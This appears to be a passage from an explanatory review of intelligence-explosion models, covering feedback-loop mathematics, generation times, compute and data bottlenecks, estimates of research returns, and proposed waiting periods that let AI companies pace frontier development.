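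### Speeding up without reaching infinity

In the model above, any r greater than 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Nothing lies between steady exponential growth and singular growth. Ord shows that this results from the form of the equation, in which A always appears raised to a power. Other equations give growth that keeps speeding up forever without an asymptote, such as

dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount every time A doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take roughly ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on. Unlike Solomonoff's intervals, these don't add up to a finite time. A would double about a million times in the first 14 years, but it would never become infinite.

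Ord suggests that AI research might follow this equation because each researcher could gain a little from the work of all the others, so that each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. But even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would slow growth further, and Ord admits that this case would matter little on its own. His main argument against singular growth is that each cycle of a feedback loop takes time.

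### Generation time

AI improves in steps. A company designs, trains and tests a new model, and only then can the model work on its successor. Ord calls the time for one cycle the generation time. Jones's equation instead represents improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to find the next.

If every generation takes the same amount of time, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the steps are. One generation a year gives only ten improvements in ten years, and ten finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Growth may still be extremely fast. For example, if the improvement in each step equals the square of the current level, growth is doubly exponential.

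Growth is singular only if infinitely many generations fit before some date. Generation times must therefore shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … does but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does not. Capability must also rise past every limit as the generations go on. Ord proves that growth in steps is singular exactly when it meets both conditions, and that greatly exceeding one cannot make up for failing the other. In one of his examples, every generation multiplies A by 2^A, which soon gives numbers too large to write down, but growth is not singular because the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and these times have no finite sum. In another, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 of a year. These times have a finite sum, so growth is singular.

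This makes generation time different from doubling time, the measure that most forecasts use. Suppose each generation takes a year, and successive generations bring one, two, four and eight doublings. The doubling time falls from a year to about six weeks and could keep falling towards zero without growth ever becoming singular. Past growth is therefore a poor guide to what comes next. If monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% continued in the same pattern, A would grow only roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, even though the early figures may look like the approach to an asymptote.

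Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, those gains probably run out soon. Better pretraining takes months to pay off. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Self-improving AI might shorten each of these loops a great deal, but each probably has some minimum. If so, Ord considers this sequence plausible:

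1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so the growth rate itself rises. This part of the curve is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. If each generation still improves AI by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. With a doubling every month, for example, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year.
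4. AI approaches a ceiling, each generation adds less, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

The ceiling could be far below the highest intelligence that physics allows. It might be the best that neural networks or silicon chips can do, or AI could stop improving before it reaches that point.

Burtsev's model has a similar speed limit, set by the delay before an improvement makes research faster. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement grows at most 2.25-fold a year, no matter how much a company spends on research.

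Extra researchers may also hit a limit within a single generation. In Jones's equation, doubling their number always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, since they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, would let more of them work in parallel. If such tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may come later, or automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

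A company can also set a minimum generation time on purpose. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considers this hopelessly inadequate. He imagines a takeoff that needs only six more generations of models, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. In Ord's model, any fixed wait rules out singular growth, but a 14-day wait still allows up to 26 generations a year.

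Long life, abundance and space settlement don't need infinite growth. Ord notes that if self-improvement made AI research ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating it, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### More efficient AI is not necessarily more intelligent

In the equation L = CA, a rise in A lets the same chips run more researchers but doesn't make any of them smarter. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. This equation resembles the thought experiment about AI that copies itself but never improves, except that each copy needs less computing as A rises.

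Hutter makes a similar distinction between speed and intelligence. If a simulated world and all the minds in it ran twice as fast, its inhabitants would notice no difference. Outside observers would see them have the same thoughts and solve the same problems in half the time, but would not see them solve problems that had been beyond them.

Chan and colleagues consider two ways to interpret A. If A measures how efficiently a trained model runs, doubling it doubles the number of AI researchers, as the equation requires. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, doubling it gives them a more capable model for the same resources. The equation then holds only if that gain in ability is worth exactly as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". The assumption may undervalue ability, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers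 might not replace one genius.

Solomonoff had the same thought after finishing his paper. He reasoned that a machine with *n* times the capacity of one scientist would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to put theirs into words. For this reason, Ord treats the efficiency model as a rough lower limit. AI that could make itself cheaper could also work on making itself smarter, and it would presumably do whichever helped more.

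A model of rising intelligence would need a scale for measuring it, and there is no agreed one. The choice of scale can affect whether progress speeds up. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is logarithmic. The choice less often affects whether progress reaches infinity, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit.

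Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a machine stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, although its reliability has only risen to 100%. Ord applies this point to the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on computer tasks like those in the test, but the same AI might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience.

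### Three loops with different speeds

The software loop leaves the stock of chips unchanged, but AI can also improve the chips or make more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for the research group Forethought, distinguish three loops. The probabilities they gave in March 2025 are very rough guesses that leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
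|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies and their equipment suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

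The fastest loop, the software one, is therefore also the least likely to accelerate. It will probably also start first, because AI companies understand their own work best and can test software without building hardware. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but Forethought estimates that doubling the number of existing chips would take about a year. The production loop also needs robots for the physical work.

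The loops reinforce each other, and their r values add. Suppose when research labour doubles, software efficiency doubles 0.7 times and chip technology doubles 0.6 times. Neither loop would accelerate alone. But the number of AI researchers depends on both, so it doubles 1.3 times, and the combined loop accelerates. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops.

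An explosion could therefore happen even if the software loop is too weak to cause one alone, but it would be more gradual. In Forethought's gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, limited by the time it takes to build factories, and becomes extremely fast only later. In a second scenario, software improves about 1,000-fold in a short burst, and progress then slows until the chip loops catch up. In a third, software improves at least a million-fold within months and helps shorten the delays in the other loops, so there is no noticeable pause.

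The order in which the predicted changes would happen depends on the scenario. If the software loop is strong, superintelligence could arrive while most factories still look as they do today. In the gradual scenario, it would arrive only after industry had expanded greatly, so part of the promised abundance would come first and help produce it.

### One group or the whole economy

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI or a small team could run such a loop largely by itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for AI that rapidly improves itself.

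Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools for improving one another. It sells almost nothing and keeps improving the tools in private until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but bursts of rapid improvement usually end quickly. By his count, at most three such bursts in human history have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

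Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

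Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term and did not see why AI would build up a larger advantage than a team of people with good tools.

Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for AI that can do all the research, because in the model with L = CA every improvement adds researchers, while Engelbart's tools, like machine tools, only made people more productive. Hanson's point about small insights is still a problem for a company whose AI does only part of the work, or whose products improve mainly because outsiders use them and find faults.

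A loop could also run through many companies without any of them controlling it. Burtsev shows that companies that share their improvements can together be above the threshold even though each alone is below it. For example, if two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and each gains another 0.4 from the other's, together they reach 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, laboratories that share freely put in less research effort than secretive ones but get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1. As before, these numbers depend on assumed strengths.

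*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of the wider version, in which research in each industry helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and just 5% of the research elsewhere, so even an economy-wide loop need not be slow. Hutter reports that Hanson himself estimated that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years with farming and every 15 years with industry. Hanson thought superhuman AI could shorten this to a month or even a week.

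Hanson expected rivals to stay close because information leaks and companies share standards, and AI has developed roughly that way so far. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. At three months per generation, that gap is little more than one generation. But if the leading company cut its generation time to a week, four months would be 17 generations, and rivals would have to learn its methods much faster than they do now to keep up.

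## What can hold the loop back

In the model with L = CA, the loop slows only because ideas get harder to find. Real AI research can also run into a bottleneck, an input that stays scarce and limits output however plentiful the others are. A company might run millions of AI researchers and still lack the chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues name four possible bottlenecks for a software intelligence explosion: compute, data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time. They find the evidence on these bottlenecks mixed, indirect or missing.

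### Compute for experiments

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the computing power for experiments stays the same. Progress speeds up a lot if careful thought can replace some of the experiments, but if every idea needs its own large test, most of the added labour is left waiting for compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra labour can keep raising research output even with fixed compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on output.

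Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added experimental compute to Jones's equation. In the notation used above, their conditions for explosive growth are:

- If σ is above 1, r must be greater than 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must be greater than 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of compute in research. If compute and labour have equal weight, r must be above 2.
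- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case even a fixed number of human researchers would cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ using headcounts, wages and chip rental prices for 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace employees with compute will buy much more compute per employee. In their data, when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, so σ is about 2.6. On this estimate, compute would not stop the loop.

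The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew throughout the period, so realistic tests of new ideas had to grow too. Although compute became much cheaper, the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies also spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, where compute gets cheaper, this suggests that they were using it to replace labour. But if experiments were getting more expensive, the same trend suggests that companies could not do without them. The second version therefore gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

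Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They say their robustness checks gave similar results, but the first estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently.

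Better extrapolation could relax this limit. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute that one full-scale test would use. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, though Chan and colleagues warn that small tests may reveal little about ever larger ones. More efficient algorithms don't help in the second version, because they reduce the compute needed for the tests and the frontier model by the same proportion.

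Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. For example, an AI company could halve the compute of randomly chosen research teams and measure how much less they discover. Old spending records cannot show this clearly, because staff, compute and model size all grew together.

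### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Training compute may also limit the loop. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes cut compute 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold cut predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

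Much of the missing progress seems to come from innovations whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The most important is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several small sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If this trend continues up to the training runs of 2023, the transformer needs 352 times less compute at that size. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text multiplies the saving by 3.7, and all the other innovations multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better rule, which both depend on the size of the training run, account for 88% of that gain. For someone with a very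 small compute budget, the whole period's algorithmic progress might have been only 20-fold, less than hardware improves in a decade.

This matters because training compute stays roughly fixed in a software intelligence explosion. An algorithm invented during one would not benefit from later, larger training runs as the transformer did. Researchers might overlook it because its advantage would look small in a low-compute test. Josephson similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

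However, the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their figure for 2023 relies on a long extrapolation. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that the finding weakens the case for an explosion but guesses that the effect is small. A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Growing training compute inflates the efficiency growth rate, especially when the comparison goes back many years. Davidson thinks AI companies probably compare each new model with last year's algorithms, and compute grows much less in one year.

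Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the result, a gain of 3.3. If the company had used the 2026 algorithms with only the 2025 amount of compute, 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5. The corrected growth rate is about three-quarters of the original. The correction makes little difference if r is far above 1, but it would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, and progress would no longer accelerate. Only the companies have the data to calculate the correction.

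### Data

Language models learn largely from internet text. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have.

In mathematics and programming, developers get round this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their attempts succeed. The method suits AI research well because an AI agent can change training software and soon see whether it works better. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment, which is slower, noisier or more expensive.

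A shortage of data might not stop the loop, but it could limit what the loop produces. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI gets better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. They also cite a more optimistic argument that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data.

### Training time and research judgement

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which helps determine how long each generation takes. Greater efficiency can shorten this, but a company that uses it to train faster gives up some of the improvement it could have made to the model. If new algorithms need a tenth of the compute, the company can train an equally capable model in nine days instead of three months, or it can train for three months again and get a better model. It can also keep improving an existing model through further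 training, without repeating the pretraining. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

AI may also lack research taste, the judgement to choose which problems and experiments are worth the effort. If people still have to make those choices, adding more AI researchers brings less and less benefit. The evidence is mixed. In some situations, AI is already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work and which next step is worth taking. But GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks, taken from OpenAI's own research, that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

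Judgement affects the compute bottleneck too. A researcher who can correctly reject nine out of ten ideas without testing them needs a tenth as many experiments. If AI acquires better judgement than people, the same chips will produce more discoveries.

### Tasks that only people can do

A simple formula shows how much the remaining human work can hold back research. Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks, AI can do a share α of them, and a fixed number of people do the rest. Even if AI labour becomes unlimited, it multiplies research output by at most

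(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1.

If AI does 80% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 20%, so each of those tasks gets five times as much human work. If tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0), this makes research 5 times as productive. If σ is 0.5, the abundant AI work partly makes up for the scarce human work, and research can become at most 25 times as productive.

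| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The formula assumes that people can switch tasks freely. If they are specialists who cannot, the limits for α = 0.8 fall to 1 (no gain) and 5.

Most of the benefit comes from automating the last few tasks. Going from 50% to 80% automation raises the limit at σ = 0 from 2 to 5, while going from 95% to 99% raises it from 20 to 100. The effect of partial automation can be small. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

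*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a model in which the limit rises as AI improves, because the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Each time that share halves, the limit doubles at σ = 0 and quadruples at σ = 0.5. So human work need not stop the loop if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The model leaves out the possibility that experimental compute becomes the bottleneck instead.

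A similar calculation works for compute. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast if σ between compute and labour were about 0.83. What would take a decade at today's pace would then take four months, although, as Whitfill and Wu point out, growth could not keep accelerating unless ideas got easier to find.

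### How far software can improve

Even with enough of every input, software cannot become more efficient forever. Forethought roughly guesses, in the table of feedback loops above, that it could improve 10¹²-fold before reaching physical limits. At the pace Cunningham and colleagues estimate for pretraining, 700-fold in seven years, that would take about 30 years.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden model software progress after AI has automated AI research. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more compute. On that assumption, 30 years of software progress equals about 15 years of recent overall AI progress. The true figure is probably lower, because the 700-fold estimate covers only pretraining and software has also improved in other ways.

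An improvement of 10¹² is about 40 doublings. In the earlier example with r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5), software would complete them in 7.0 years, only six months before the model reaches infinity. The ceiling would prevent the infinity but hardly slow the explosion before it, unless improvements became much harder to find as software approached the limit. In the example with r = 0.86, the same doublings would take just over a century, and other limits would probably matter first.

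### Algorithms and chips in late 2026

Anthropic's recent statements and spending give a mixed picture of how much compute matters. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, expects that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). However, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than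 10²⁶ operations.

These claims are about training compute rather than experimental compute, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Some of this pays for serving customers, so we can't tell from the total how much compute the research needs.

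The Anthropic figures are some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Gundlach and colleagues, which is that algorithms stop improving once training runs stop growing. But they provide little information about experimental compute, which may have grown very quickly.

### Limits that people choose

AI companies and governments can also slow the loop deliberately. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that the law should require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small trial of this idea. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Amodei argues that this delay is "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more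 than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

A six-week delay may be substantial in a race between companies, but it probably does little to slow the loop itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues.

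Waiting periods slow the loop more, since they keep each new model out of it for a while. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and explains that even these delays are modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A limit on research compute would slow the loop further. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use at most 15% of their compute for research on making AI more capable and move the rest to customers and safety research.

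| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
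| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't confirm one another. If AI labour can easily replace experimental compute, the cap would cause a delay of less than a year.

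Kaplan discusses another kind of limit, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would agree on limits for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in relying on loss alone. For example, it does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

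Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risks very small. American companies would lose their lead if they slowed down for that long on their own, so Lifland concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

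## How strong the loop is now

Whether delays of a few weeks or months matter depends on how strong the loop already is. Some researchers estimate r, which shows whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all of the research. Others measure how much AI speeds up its own development today, while people still do much of the work. Even if r is above 1, the loop can be weak today because it can't run at full strength until AI does most of the tasks.

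### Inferring r from past progress

AI does not yet do all AI research, but r can also be estimated for human research. If software efficiency doubled 14 times while cumulative research effort doubled 10 times, r would be 1.4. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such comparisons in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and they consider image recognition the most relevant. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

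The values for other fields are very different. Epoch's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The result is 4, but they warn readers not to rely on it.

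Most of these figures cover only efficiency. New abilities and improvements made after pretraining might each double r, so Eth and Davidson put it at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, while a software intelligence explosion would happen with a fixed stock of chips. The threshold of 1 is one doubling from either end of that range.

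Five months later, Davidson and Houlden put a number on each adjustment:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| × 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | New hardware no longer opens up easy discoveries at larger scales | 1.7 |
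| − 0.5 | Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final 1.2 is close to the starting value only because large corrections nearly cancel. The first correction assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If doubling efficiency were worth only one, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

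### How large the speed-up might be

If r is slightly above 1, the result could be more or less dramatic depending on how much research speeds up on the day AI takes it over, and on how much further software can improve.

Davidson and Houlden start with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up much less, since experiments don't get faster and researchers duplicate one another's work. In their simple model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by another 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. Five AI researchers who answered a survey gave estimates equivalent to a speed-up of 10 times when asked about the total, and 28 times when asked about each source separately.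 Davidson and Houlden estimate a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy discoveries.

To estimate the remaining room for improvement, they compare AI with the human brain. They estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, while the AI in their scenario might take 10²⁸ to train, so matching human learning would reduce the operations needed by a factor of 10,000. They think AI could then learn more efficiently than people do, by using better data and learning for longer than a human lifetime. They put the total room for improvement at a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶, though much of it is guesswork.

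Simulations with random values from these ranges give the following chances:

| Progress from software alone, at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT are roughly three years' worth of AI progress apart. Davidson and Houlden credit software with only half of recent progress, so covering that distance without more compute would take six years' worth of software progress. They don't expect 30 years' worth in a single year unless AI finds a radically different way to make progress.

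These results fall between two common positions, that an intelligence explosion is a fantasy and that it would be over in days. They also depend on labour being able to replace experimental compute fairly well (σ = 1). If the elasticity is nearer to zero, as in the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, the burst would be much smaller. Chan and colleagues make a similar calculation with Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They find that if r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

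### Does the loop already sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would accelerate now if staff and compute stopped growing. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

The first is the return to research. Each year, AI software has become about three times as efficient, and the staff and compute used in research have also roughly tripled, so the return is about 1.

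The second shows how much a model's capabilities rise when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. When it rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e), the score rises by about 6.5 points.

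The third, ε, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index. Nobody has measured it, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be:

1 × 6.5 × ε > 1, so ε > 0.15

To reach the threshold, each one-point rise in the score must make research at least 15% more productive. If algorithms become 1% more efficient, the score rises by 0.065 points. At 15% a point, that makes research about 1% more productive, just enough to replace the original gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

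The gains so far seem smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent, and Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Studies from the start of that period had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

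4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% a point. Gains of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

So the loop plausibly did not sustain itself over that period, but the comparison has two weaknesses. It averages over all 16 points, and the latest ones probably helped research more than the earliest. The threshold also depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at frontier scale to tenfold for all of model development. The threshold rises to 18% a point with the lower figure and falls to about 7% with the higher one, in which case gains of 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share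 of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Two returns that must both exceed 1

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two ways for AI to get better at research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Each has its own version of r, and in the model an explosion requires both to be greater than 1.

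If only efficiency improves, AI work becomes almost free, but people still have to do the remaining tasks, and their speed limits how fast research can go. If only capability improves, the company spreads a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more tasks, and their progress slows as ideas get harder to find. The lower of the two returns therefore determines how the loop behaves in the long run.

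Efficiency returns are close to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research labour has grown about 2.4-fold. In continuous growth rates, this gives

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability returns are harder to estimate because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to better software. The estimate also depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. If METR's test tasks are typical, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45, which means that when cumulative research effort doubles, the limit that human-only tasks place on research rises 11-fold, far more than the twofold rise needed.

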